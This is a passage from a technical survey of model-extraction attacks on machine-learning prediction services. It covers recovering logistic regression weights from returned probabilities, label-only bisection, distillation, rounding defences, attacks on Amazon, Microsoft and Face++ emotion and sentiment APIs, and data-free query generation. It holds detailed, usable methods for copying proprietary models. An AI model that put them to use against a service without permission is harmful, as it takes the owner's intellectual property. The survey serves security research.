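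Accuracy is also the wrong measure for an attacker who wants fidelity. True labels contain none of the victim's mistakes, so a copy can learn those mistakes only from the victim's outputs, and it learns them poorly from hard labels on training photographs. When Oliynyk and colleagues gave the copy the victim's architecture and 45,000 original photographs, it repeated between 95 and 98 percent of the victim's correct answers and between 21 and 51 percent of its errors. Some of those shared errors must come from photographs that any classifier would get wrong. Neither group measured how many, which would require training a model on the true labels and counting how often it makes the same mistakes.

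## What a probability vector reveals that a single label does not

In the attacks described so far, replacing soft labels with hard ones reduced the copy's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to two-thirds. A model small enough to steal with school algebra shows where the difference comes from, and parts of the argument also apply to deep networks.

### Logistic regression with exact probabilities

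Logistic regression is a classifier for two classes. Suppose a lender uses one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, based on 100 numerical features such as income and age. The model has a weight for each feature, $w_1, \dots, w_{100}$, and a constant $b$. It computes a score $s$ and turns it into a probability of repayment:

$$s = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

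This is softmax for two classes, with $s$ as the difference between the two logits. If the service returns $p$, the attacker can undo the last step:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker can calculate the left side, the log-odds, from the API's answer. On the right side, the attacker knows $x$, having chosen it, but doesn't know $w$ and $b$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in 101 unknowns, and 101 queries are enough to recover the whole model, as long as no equation follows from the others.

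The simplest first query is an applicant whose features are all zero, so that the log-odds equal $b$. If the service returns 0.2689, the log-odds are −1, so $b = -1$. The next query sets the first feature to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. If the service returns 0.6225, the log-odds are 0.5, so $w_1 = 1.5$. Another 99 queries, one for each remaining feature, give the other weights. If the service rejects such applicants, 101 random ones will almost certainly work too.

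The attacker needs no data about real applicants, because the same formula holds for every input. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of queries also does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so stealing this model takes 101 queries whether it was trained on a thousand loans or a million.

### The same model with labels only

Now suppose the service returns only "repay" or "default", depending on whether $s$ is positive or negative. A single answer no longer gives an equation. The attacker can still get one by finding an input on the decision boundary, where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The usual method is bisection:

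1. Find one input that the service labels "repay" and one that it labels "default". The boundary must cross the line between them.
2. Query the midpoint, and use it to replace whichever end has the same label.
3. Repeat. Each query halves the stretch of line that contains the boundary, so 20 queries shrink it to about a millionth of its original length.
4. Keep one of the two starting inputs, pair it with a different input from the other class, and find another boundary point.

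Locating 100 boundary points at 20 queries each takes 2,000 queries, plus those needed to find the starting inputs. Finding those inputs could take many queries if the model almost never predicts one of the classes.

The attacker needs 100 points instead of 101 because labels don't determine the common scale of $w$ and $b$, as in Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters. The labels do determine its sign, because they show which side of the boundary is "repay".

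The confidences depend on the missing scale. If the copy's weights and constant are all twice the victim's, an applicant with a score of 1 in the victim model has a repayment probability of 0.73 under the victim and 0.88 under the copy. Both models approve the same applicants, so the copy is good enough for someone who wants to know how to get a loan, but not for a rival lender who wants to set interest rates by risk, because its risk estimates are wrong. One exact probability from the victim, for any input off the boundary, would determine the scale.

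Bisection is close to optimal here when the API returns only labels. Each label carries at most one bit, and determining 100 numbers to about one part in a million takes 20 bits each, or 2,000 bits in total. A probability can carry much more than one bit. When Tramèr and colleagues tested Amazon's service, it returned probabilities with 16 significant digits, enough to hold about 53 bits.

### How large the gap was in the 2016 attacks

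Tramèr and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on models trained on public datasets. The table gives the average number of queries.

| Victim | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Softmax regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | 108,200 |

For two classes, the attack with probabilities worked through above produced a copy that agreed with the victim on every input tested. The label-only attack, Lowd and Meek's, needed about 50 queries per parameter instead of the 20 in the loan example. An attacker who can tolerate a few errors needs fewer queries. With active learning, Tramèr and colleagues reached 99 percent agreement after 827 queries on average.

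With several classes, they treated the answers as non-linear equations and solved them numerically, using as many queries as the model has parameters. For the digit classifier, with 64 features and ten classes, that was 650. In principle, 65 exact answers would be enough to determine every probability the model can produce. The logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between two logits, and the logits in this kind of model are linear in $x$, so taking log-ratios makes the equations linear again. The label-only attack on this classifier used 65,000 queries, so the factor of 100 in the table understates how much the probabilities can reduce the number of queries.

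For the neural network, the label-only copies agreed with the victim on 99.16 percent of test inputs, even with 20 times as many queries as the copies made with probabilities, which agreed on more than 99.9 percent.

Equation solving can also recover training data if the model's formula contains it. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with kernel logistic regression, which classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples. They attacked a digit classifier that stored 20 handwritten digits. They solved for the pixels of those digits along with the weights, and recovered recognisable images of the digits.

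Decision trees need a different method, because their probabilities do not vary smoothly. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether income is above some threshold, and every input that ends at the same leaf gets the same label and confidence. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence to identify the leaf. Two leaves labeled "repay" can be told apart if one has a confidence of 0.91302 and the other 0.87554. They changed one feature at a time, and a new confidence value meant that the input had crossed one of the tree's thresholds.

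### Similar classes

A deep network has too many parameters for this kind of algebra to be routine, so most attackers train a copy instead. The probabilities still help, partly because they show which classes the victim model treats as similar. For the cat photograph, the soft label gives dog a probability of 0.243 and truck 0.012. A copy trained on this label learns that the cat looks somewhat like a dog, and so also learns a little about dogs.

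Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks on the output probabilities of large ones, a method they called distillation. Large networks often assign nearly all the probability to one class, leaving tiny probabilities for the rest. To make these larger, Hinton et al. divided every logit by a temperature $T$ above 1 before applying the softmax.

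Take a clearer photograph of a cat, with logits of 12 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities ($T = 1$) | 0.99748 | 0.00247 | 0.000006 |
| The same, rounded to two decimals | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Probabilities at $T = 4$ | 0.617 | 0.138 | 0.031 |

An attacker cannot set the temperature of someone else's service, but can compute its effect from exact probabilities. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. This doesn't work if rounding has turned the small probabilities into zeros, because only the hard label remains.

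The temperature matters because training with the cross-entropy loss changes the copy's logit for class $k$ in proportion to $q_k - t_k$, where $q_k$ is the copy's probability and $t_k$ is the target. For the clear photograph, the soft and hard targets differ by only 0.0025 for cat and for dog, so training on either has nearly the same effect. At $T = 4$, the target for cat is 0.617 instead of 1, which is a substantial difference. When copies trained on a confident victim's soft and hard labels are equally good, the training method may have made little use of the small probabilities. An attacker might get more out of the same answers by raising the temperature.

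### Information that has nothing to do with similarity

Soft labels help even when the classes are meaningless, so similarity between classes cannot fully explain their value. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave random inputs random labels and trained a network, the teacher, until it had memorised them all. They then trained a second network, the student, on some of the same inputs and tested it on the rest. The data had no pattern to learn, so a student trained on the labels alone could do no better than chance.

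In the smallest example, with three classes, students trained on the labels of 60 percent of the inputs classified about 30 percent of the rest correctly, roughly chance. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same inputs got about 50 percent right. In a larger test, the teacher was GPT-2, an early language model, which had memorised a random class out of 1,000 for each of 6,000 number sequences. Students trained on soft labels for 80 percent of the sequences gave the memorised class for 65.2 percent of the remaining sequences, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

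Logistic regression shows how this is possible. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a two-class teacher with 1,600 features and no constant term, which left 1,600 unknown weights. Once the student had the scores for about 1,600 inputs, it could solve for those weights, and it then classified at least 99 percent of the hidden inputs correctly. Each score depends on all the weights, so enough scores determine the teacher's output on every other input, including the examples the teacher memorised.

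The same experiments show that soft labels pass on a teacher's failures. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, and stopped training some of them after they had memorised their training examples but before they had learned to add. Students trained on these teachers' soft labels at a temperature of 10 failed on new sums much as their teachers did. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard labels, some students learned to add and did better than their teachers. An attacker who wants fidelity needs a student that reproduces the teacher's errors, though one who wants accuracy might prefer a student that outperforms the teacher.

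These conditions favoured the students, because the data was artificial and most students had the teacher's architecture. Even with GPT-2, no student recovered everything. Still, the results show that a probability vector contains information about the victim that no human labeller could supply.

### Distance and direction

Probabilities also indicate how close an input is to the boundary. The logarithm of the ratio of the cat probability to the dog probability is 1 for the first cat photograph and 6 for the clear one, so the first is probably much closer to the boundary. For logistic regression, dividing this log-ratio by the length of the vector $w$ gives the exact distance. A deep network's slope varies from place to place, so the log-ratio is only a rough guide. Both photographs have the hard label "cat", so an attacker who sees only labels has to search for the boundary to learn which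 photograph is closer. Bisection takes around 20 queries per direction.

Finally, probabilities show which way the output moves when the input changes. Suppose a two-class model gives an image a score of 1, and the score rises at a rate of 2 as one pixel gets brighter. Brightening the pixel by 0.001 moves the probability from 0.7311 to 0.7315. The attacker can calculate the slope from this difference and repeat the test for other pixels. An attacker who sees only the label, which stays the same, learns only that the change did not cross the boundary. Attacks that train a generator to make their queries often depend on such slopes.

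Attacks that recover exact parameters depend even more on numerical scores. In a ReLU network, the output is a straight-line function of the input until some neuron switches on or off, where the slope changes abruptly. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker moving from a photograph of a dog to one of a car. With logits, the attacker can see each bend in the output and so find the points where some neuron inside the network has an input of exactly zero. With labels, the answer is "dog" up to the boundary and "car" beyond it, so the attacker learns only that the two highest logits are equal at the boundary and can't see the bends on either side.

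### Why counting bits does not settle the matter

In general, a hard label from a classifier with $K$ classes can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which gives the 3.3 bits for ten classes. Dividing the size of a probability vector by this number is a poor way to estimate how many hard labels it replaces. In the ten-class service, nine probabilities with 16 digits each can hold nearly 480 bits, so the calculation would equate one soft label with about 145 hard ones, but measured gaps range from nothing to factors of 50 or 100.

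A label carries the maximum possible information only if the attacker considers all classes equally likely. Suppose a copy of a ten-class model predicts the victim's label 90 percent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. The next label then carries about 0.8 bits on average. At 99 percent, it carries about 0.1 bits. Labels for ordinary photographs therefore add less information as the copy improves, which is why attackers look for inputs near the victim's decision boundary.

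The 480 bits are also a maximum. Many of the digits add no new information about how the victim classifies real photographs. An attacker with the right formula can solve equations that use nearly every digit, but training a network by small adjustments uses them much less efficiently.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, give a more careful comparison. They assume a finite number of inputs $S$ and classes $A$, and treat each input as unrelated to the others. After $n$ queries, the student's worst-case error in estimating the teacher's probabilities shrinks at these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms:

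| What each answer contains | Error |
|---|---|
| A label | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ |
| A label and its probability | $SA/n$ |
| All the probabilities | $S/n$ |

A student trained on labels needs four times as many queries to halve its error, while one trained on probabilities needs twice as many. With the full vector, the number of queries needed does not depend on the number of classes. Zhao and Zhu also prove that labels alone can be almost as good when the teacher is nearly certain of every answer, because there is little left to estimate.

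These labels are random draws from the teacher's probabilities, as when a language model picks its next word. If cat has a probability of 0.660, repeated queries return "cat" about two times in three, and the frequencies gradually reveal the probabilities. A service that always returns the most likely (top-1) label returns "cat" every time, so repeating the query adds no information. If a network's answers on different inputs were unrelated, no number of top-1 labels would reveal the probabilities. Copying from top-1 labels works in practice only because those answers are related.

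### The top few scores

Services can also return something between a full vector and a bare label, such as the top label and its score. With two classes, this gives the same information as the full vector, because the two probabilities sum to one. 101 queries would still be enough to steal the loan model.

With more classes, the attacker has to fill in the missing scores. *ES Attack* (2020), which uses none of the victim's data, keeps the scores it receives and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If there are six classes and the service returns only the top two scores, 0.5 and 0.3, the other four classes get 0.05 each. For the first cat photograph, the top score alone would give cat 0.660 and every other class 0.038. This preserves the victim's confidence in cat but loses the information that the photograph resembles a dog. The top two scores would restore the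 whole vector, because the other eight classes have equal probabilities.

In the *ES Attack* experiments, returning only the top class lowered the best copy's accuracy by 2.86 percent on average. The drop was mainly on CIFAR-10, and the copies improved on two collections of handwritten characters. Handwritten characters are easy to classify, and good classifiers are nearly always confident about them, so the missing scores were probably close to zero.

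The value of a partial score also depends on how the attacker uses it. Zhao and Zhu examined an obvious adaptation of the usual loss, in which each sampled label is weighted by its probability. They proved that it gives the wrong answer however many queries the attacker makes, because likely classes are sampled more often and also count for more each time. With true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the copy ends up with 0.69 and 0.31. A loss based on squared errors in the logits avoids this problem and achieves the rate in the table.

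Small scores may matter most to an attacker who wants the victim's memorised data. When Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest entries of each soft label to zero, student models became worse at recovering the hidden examples. They suggest that returning only the highest scores may keep memorised information from passing to a student.

### Rounded scores

Rounding probabilities protects a model less than one might expect. With rounding to two decimal places, a returned 0.50 means the true value is between 0.495 and 0.505, so the log-odds are between −0.02 and 0.02. For a returned 0.99, the log-odds could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. An attacker solving equations can therefore query inputs near the boundary, where rounding adds the least error to the log-odds, and can send more than the minimum number of queries so that the errors partly cancel.

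Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on softmax models with rounded probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the attack with labels only. Attacks on decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, since it can make two leaves look alike. For two of the trees, the attacks were unaffected until the probabilities were rounded to two decimals, but for others, rounding to three or four decimals seriously weakened them.

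Rounding is a greater obstacle to measuring slopes. In the pixel example, both 0.7311 and 0.7315 round to 0.73, so the slope seems to be zero. An attacker can get around this by taking a bigger step, as long as the slope stays the same over that step. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 moves the rounded probability from 0.73 to 0.77, which gives an estimated slope of 2.1 against a true value of 2. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, describe an attack that overcomes rounding by measuring slopes over longer intervals. They conclude that limiting the precision of the outputs does not generally prevent the recovery of exact parameters.

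Copies trained by imitation lose little fidelity when scores are rounded to five coarse levels, according to a test on commercial services. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, noticed that Google's facial emotion recognition service returned five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of numbers. They simulated this with Amazon and Face++, which did return numbers, by replacing each score with the midpoint of a broad range, so that a score from 0.5 up to 0.7, for example, became 0.6. Across four collections of face images, the copies of Amazon's model lost 1.68 points of fidelity on average. For Face++, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.98 points to a gain of 0.43.

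### Few points or many queries

Controlled experiments appear to disagree about how much probabilities help an attacker train a copy. In *PRADA* (2018), giving the attacker probabilities instead of labels raised the copy's agreement with the victim by at most 3 percentage points. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) reports that on CIFAR-10, an attack using labels needed about 64 times as many queries as attacks using probabilities.

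The two results could both be true of the same attack because they measure different things. *PRADA* compares the copies after a fixed number of queries, while the other paper measures how many more queries the label-only attacker needs. Copies improve slowly once they are good. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests with original photographs, the last 3 points of fidelity took 4.5 times as many queries. A small advantage at a fixed number of queries can therefore correspond to a large difference in the number of queries needed, and a provider who charges per query should care more about the second measure.

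When relevant inputs are plentiful, a student trained only on labels is almost as accurate as one trained on probabilities. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) offers an explanation. A very large network often puts nearly all the probability on one class, and its probabilities may be poor estimates of how uncertain each case is. The student doesn't need them if the teacher labels a large pool of new examples and the correct class is usually clearly more likely than the others. Many labeled examples on both sides of a boundary show where it runs, though less efficiently than bisection.

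How much probabilities help depends on the attacker's goal. In *PRADA*, they barely improved agreement on ordinary test images but helped much more with adversarial examples. With 50 starting images per class of handwritten digits, 48 percent of the adversarial examples made with a label-only copy fooled the victim, compared with 65 percent for a copy trained on probabilities. When the attacker wanted the victim to predict one particular wrong class, the figures were 16 and 20 percent. Adversarial examples depend on the shape of the decision boundary and the slopes of the model's outputs around it, which agreement on ordinary test images hardly measures.

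Probabilities matter more when the queries are few or less relevant, or when there are many classes to tell apart, as the earlier results with random noise and bird species showed. An irrelevant image may get the same label as thousands of others but different probabilities. But an attack needs enough queries for these small differences to add up. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) gave several attacks full probabilities but only 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Five earlier attacks, which train a generator during the attack, produced copies with 10.7 to 13.4 percent accuracy, when guessing among the ten classes would give about 10 percent. With so few queries, their generators made only noise. The paper's own attack used images from a diffusion model, the same type of image generator as Stable Diffusion, and its copy reached 88.8 percent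 with the same number of queries and also with full probabilities.

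## What real services return and what data attackers hold

An attacker can use full probabilities only if the service returns them. Sanyal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most prediction APIs return only the top label, and Yuan and colleagues also treat this as the typical case. Both groups state this as background to their label-only attacks, not as a finding.

### What the documentation shows

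Google and Amazon both sell general image-labelling services that list what is in a photograph. Google Cloud returns each label with a score between 0 and 1. Amazon's service, described in *DetectLabels* from its cloud division, AWS, returns up to 1,000 labels, each with a confidence in percent. It leaves out labels below 55 percent unless the customer sets a different cut-off. For customers who train their own image model on Amazon's platform, AWS also returns a name and a confidence for every label above a threshold.

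Other services sort each input into one of a few fixed classes, such as emotions or sentiments. Liang and colleagues used several of these services in 2023 and recorded their outputs.

| Service | What it returns | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google, image labels | List of labels, each with a score | Google Cloud |
| Amazon, image labels | Up to 1,000 labels above a cut-off, each with a score | AWS |
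| Amazon, customer-trained image models | Labels above a threshold, each with a score | AWS |
| Amazon, facial emotion | Scores for all 8 classes | Liang and colleagues |
| Face++, facial emotion | Scores for all 7 classes | Liang and colleagues |
| Microsoft, facial emotion (since withdrawn) | Scores for all 7 classes | Liang and colleagues |
| Google, facial emotion | One of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | Liang and colleagues |
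| Amazon, sentiment of a text | Scores for all 4 classes | Liang and colleagues |
| Microsoft, sentiment of a text | Scores for all 3 classes | Liang and colleagues |

None of these services returns only a top label, so the claim by Sanyal and colleagues is wrong for them. The numerical scores are also precise. Amazon's documentation shows a confidence of 98.4629 percent for a lighthouse, and Google's shows 0.87294734 for a street. Rounding scores to four or five decimals made no difference to the 2016 attacks on softmax models.

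The claim may still hold for models that companies use in their own products. An email provider moves a message to the spam folder without showing a score, and a lender's app may show only "approved" or "declined". It is unclear how common this is. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about access to their models, but chose not to distinguish labels from scores. Label-only attacks would matter even if every service returned scores today, because a provider can withhold or distort the scores without changing the top label.

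### Why a confidence score is not a probability vector

A softmax classifier chooses among classes that exclude one another, so its probabilities add up to 1. An image-labelling service scores each label separately, because one photograph may show both a lighthouse and the sea, so its scores can add up to more than 1. Amazon's example gives 98.4629 percent for lighthouse, 79.2097 for rock and 75.061 for sea, a total of about 253 percent. Google's example gives 0.87 for "Street" and 0.85 for "Snapshot".

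Such a model usually gives each label its own raw score and turns that score into a probability with the formula from the loan example. Amazon and Google may calculate their scores differently, but scores that add up to more than 1 cannot come from a single softmax over all the labels.

Missing scores are harder to guess when the scores don't have to add up to 1. If a ten-class softmax classifier gives cat a probability of 0.95, the other nine classes share the remaining 0.05, and an attacker who divides it equally among them will be close. Without that constraint, a score of 0.98 for lighthouse doesn't limit any other label's score. A label missing from Amazon's default list could have any score below 55 percent, though an attacker can see more labels by lowering the cut-off, which Amazon lets customers set anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The copy also needs a separate yes-or-no loss for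 each label, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the standard attack compares lists that each add up to 1.

Separate scores can also reveal more than softmax probabilities. The ratio of two softmax probabilities gives only the difference between their logits, but if a score is computed with the loan formula, its log-odds equal the logit itself. For the lighthouse, that logit would be about 4.16.

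However, several scores may provide no more information than one. For a photograph of a tulip, Amazon's documentation shows "flower", "plant" and "tulip" with the same confidence, 99.0562 percent. The service arranges its labels in a hierarchy and returns the broader labels along with the specific one, apparently with the specific label's score.

### Attacks on commercial services

Liang and colleagues attacked the emotion services of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese face-recognition platform, and the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft. For each attack, they sent 80 percent of a public dataset to the service, trained a copy on the returned scores, and measured fidelity on the other 20 percent. The copies of the emotion models started from random weights, except in experiments on pretraining.

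Fidelity varied between services. On the RAFDB face photographs, it was about 84 percent for Microsoft and 64 percent for Amazon. One likely reason is that Amazon sorts faces into eight emotions, while the other services sort them into seven. Differences in training data and processing, which outsiders can't see, may explain the rest.

The attacks needed few queries. Querying Microsoft's API with 256 photographs from RAFDB produced a copy with 68.9 percent fidelity. Fidelity rose to 77.4 percent with 1,024 photographs and 84.4 percent with the full set of about 12,000. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, querying with the full set would have cost about $6.

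Techniques that help in the laboratory did less here. Choosing queries by active learning never raised fidelity by as much as one point and often lowered it. Using larger versions of the same network made almost no difference. Pretraining helped a lot for text but only slightly for faces. A copy of Amazon's sentiment model agreed with it on 36.4 percent of film reviews when trained from scratch and on 84.5 percent when it started as a pretrained language model.

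The choice of photographs mattered more than any of these techniques except pretraining on text. Liang and colleagues tested each copy on all four collections of faces. The table gives the results for Amazon's service.

| Queries from | Number of queries | Fidelity on KDEF | On RAFDB | On EXPW | On FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | about 3,000 | 77.8% | 33.6% | 37.4% | 33.4% |
| RAFDB | 12,000 | 59.9% | 63.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
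| EXPW | 27,000 | 67.4% | 57.4% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| FER+ | 3,000 | 55.2% | 48.3% | 53.1% | 63.2% |

The people photographed for KDEF were told to exaggerate their expressions, while the other three collections contain ordinary photographs. The copy trained on KDEF matched the service on 78 percent of other KDEF images but on little more than a third of ordinary faces, so an attacker who tested it only on KDEF would overestimate how well it worked. The number of queries does not explain this, because FER+ has about as many images as KDEF and its copy did much better on the other collections. The copy trained on EXPW, the largest collection, was the most useful overall, and it matched the service on FER+ images more often than the copy trained on FER+ did.

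Training the copy on a different kind of data reduced agreement less for text. When trained on film reviews, a copy of Microsoft's sentiment model agreed with the service on 90.5 percent of Yelp reviews, which are mostly about local businesses, compared with 92.2 percent for a copy trained on Yelp reviews. The gap was wider for Amazon's model, whose copies agreed with it on 80.7 and 90.9 percent.

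The copies were poor tools for planning further attacks. On adversarial examples, agreement between the emotion services and their copies was mostly 15 to 24 percent. All these figures come from public datasets. Paying customers' photographs may look different, so the copies' fidelity on them is unknown.

### What changed between 2020 and 2022

To study change over time, Liang and colleagues used *HAPI* (2022), a dataset of 1,761,417 queries to commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others, with their answers from 2020 to 2022. They trained copies on each year's answers as if an attacker had collected them that year. *HAPI* includes only the highest score for each query, so they divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

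Little changed for most services and datasets. The largest shift was in Microsoft's emotion service. Between 2020 and 2021, it changed its predicted emotion for about 4 percent of the FER+ photographs and became 3 points more accurate on them, and the copy's fidelity rose by 5.9 points. Over the same period, Amazon's sentiment service changed its answer for about 17 percent of film reviews, and fidelity fell by 2.4 points. The following year, Amazon's service changed fewer than 1 percent of its answers, and fidelity hardly changed.

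Liang and colleagues attribute these shifts to ordinary model updates and suspect that most providers had no specific defence against model stealing. The stored answers are weak evidence for this suspicion, because they could reveal a defence that alters the answers to ordinary queries but not one that detects and blocks suspicious customers.

The updates also make a copy go out of date. Even a perfect copy of Amazon's 2020 sentiment model would have agreed with the 2021 model on only 83 percent of the film reviews. A thief who wants a working sentiment model may not care, but someone using the copy to plan attacks on the live service would have to keep querying the service.

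### How many models are open to queries

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 35.3 percent of participants said that outsiders could both query their model and see its outputs, the basic requirements for model stealing. In about another 10 percent of cases, outsiders could see outputs but not choose the inputs, a situation that few papers study.

Where companies allow queries, they tend to allow either very few or any number. Of all participants, 15.5 percent reported a limit below 100 and 15.6 percent reported no limit. Only about 12 percent reported a limit between 100 and 100,000, although the attacks in 25 of the 40 papers that Grosse and colleagues compared need a number of queries in that range. Those attacks would also work where there is no limit, so the 12 percent figure understates how many models are vulnerable to them. The percentages are rough because nearly a fifth of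 participants skipped the question, and Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and social media.

### Is similar data easy to find?

Oliynyk and colleagues argue in *Attackers Can Do Better* that images are now so widely available that an attacker could plausibly collect some for the victim's task, which may make attacks with same-problem data the most threatening kind. Yuan and colleagues argue the opposite for models that have to resist tampering, such as those that verify a face before a payment. They reason that companies probably train such models on sensitive or private data, and that attackers will struggle to find similar data in public. Neither group measured how available the data is. Yuan and colleagues tested their own attack on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of subjects such as cats and trucks, and similar photographs are publicly available.

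The disagreement is mostly about which victims the authors have in mind, and the answer differs by field.

**Everyday objects** are the easy case. A web search for the class names finds thousands of suitable photographs.

Face images are easier for attackers to obtain than Yuan and colleagues suggest. A company's own face images are private, but several public collections exist, including the four that Liang and colleagues used. The difficulty is knowing which collection resembles the service's data, and the KDEF results show how much a bad choice weakens the attack. But some other approaches do not work for faces. Liang and colleagues point out that commercial services reject images of random noise, which attacks with synthetic queries often start from.

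**Medical images** are harder to obtain because hospitals have to protect patients' records. The closest experiment, on eye disease in Knockoff Nets, compared copies trained on the victim's own scans with copies trained on ImageNet photographs. Researchers can make this comparison only if they have the scans, so experiments on "private" tasks tend to use tasks for which data is available. We may therefore learn little from them about tasks whose data researchers can't get.

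**Industrial tasks** may be the hardest to find data for. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to find faults in its own circuit boards. Photographs of these boards may exist only in its factory, and photographs of faulty ones are rare even there. An attacker could use pictures of other boards, but these would contain few examples of the faults the model was built to find.

The data an attacker holds depends as much on who the attacker is as on the field. A rival manufacturer has its own circuit boards, and a hospital that subscribes to a diagnostic service has its own scans, but a stranger who pays for access has neither. Attackers like the manufacturer and the hospital also have the most obvious use for a copy of the model.

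In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 47.1 percent of participants whose companies kept their training data closed said that none of it came from public sources, and 17.4 percent said that more than half did. When some of the data is public, an attacker might be able to download that part. Even when none of it is, similar data may be easy to find, because a shop's private photographs of shoes look much like other photographs of shoes.

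Grosse and colleagues also found that industrial datasets often have fewer features than those in security research. Many industrial models presumably use business records instead of images, and an attacker can't find thousands of customer records through a web search. The argument that similar data is easy to find therefore applies mainly to photographs.

### What the literature assumes

Yuan and colleagues wrote that most research assumes attackers get soft labels and have similar data. *Attackers Can Do Better* surveys 44 papers on copying image classifiers and shows a more even spread of assumptions.

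| Outputs the attacker uses | Papers |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, never labels alone | 17 |
| Labels, never probabilities | 15 |
| Both, in separate experiments | 10 |
| Gradients, or not stated | 2 |

Only about a quarter of the papers test the standard setting. Eight test the hardest setting, in which the attacker receives only labels and uses artificial queries. The survey includes papers published after Yuan and colleagues wrote, so the balance may have shifted.

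Oliynyk and colleagues report that 49 percent of the papers use unrelated images, 33 percent use original data, 27 percent use artificial images and 18 percent use data from the same problem. Some papers use more than one kind.

### Why results are hard to compare

CloudLeak, an earlier attack, reached 81 percent fidelity and 58 percent accuracy against Face++ on the KDEF faces. Liang and colleagues reached 74 percent fidelity and 66 percent accuracy against the same service, also on KDEF. But CloudLeak was tested on synthetic images, while Liang and colleagues tested on real photographs and trained their copy from scratch. Because of these differences, we cannot tell from the figures which attack is better or whether Face++ became harder to copy.

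In their August 2025 recommendations, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues find similar problems across 47 papers. One is that papers use the same terms for different attackers. When researchers train the victim on half of a dataset and give the attacker the other half, some papers call the attacker's half original data and others call it same-problem data. Supposedly unrelated datasets can also share classes or images with the victim's training set. Some researchers remove the overlap, while others leave it in and report its size.

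Only 7 of the 47 papers report whether the victim started from pretrained weights, and only 18 report this for the copy. Pretraining made a large difference in the experiments with generated images, and it can matter enough that it could easily hide the effect of a new attack method.

No single metric appears in all 47 papers. In the survey of 44 papers, 26 report accuracy without fidelity. All but two of the 47 papers attack models trained on CIFAR-10 or on small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion MNIST). Success on easy images does not always carry over to harder ones. For example, one attack that queries with random noise works on digit classifiers but fails on CIFAR-10.

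To avoid these problems, researchers should state what data, outputs, architecture and pretrained weights the attacker has, and count validation queries as part of the query budget. They should report fidelity as well as accuracy, give the victim's accuracy alongside the copy's, and leave standard test sets unchanged so that later papers can use the same ones.

Oliynyk and colleagues want researchers to test their attacks on real services as well as in controlled experiments. Controlled experiments are still useful because a provider may update its model partway through a test, and an outsider usually has no access to the test set needed to measure accuracy on the original task. Copying a company's model without permission, even for research, may also damage the company's intellectual property.

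## Generating queries without data when probabilities are returned

An attacker with no photographs can use the returned probabilities to improve made-up queries during the attack. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (usually called DFME), each trained a generator to produce these queries.

### Why random noise makes poor queries

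The simplest made-up image is random noise, in which every pixel has a random value unrelated to its neighbours. The attacker in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019) used only noise. This can work because image classifiers don't give every class the same probability when shown noise, so the probabilities they return contain some information about the victim.

Querying with noise is enough for easy tasks. Truong and colleagues used noise to query a house-number classifier and got a copy with 84.1 percent accuracy, against the victim's 96.2 percent. The same method gave 10.0 percent on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. Kariyappa and colleagues also got 10 percent on CIFAR-10, and 18.6 percent on a dataset with 43 types of traffic sign.

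Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, looked for the reason in the victim's answers. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over the classes, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k a_k \log a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the average probability the victim gives to class $k$ over all the queries. With ten equally common classes, $H$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. The third column below converts each entropy into the number of equally common classes that would produce it, which is $e^H$.

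| Queries sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 1.05 | 2.9 | 18.4% |
| House numbers | 1.10 | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 other classes) | 2.16 | 8.7 | 88.8% |
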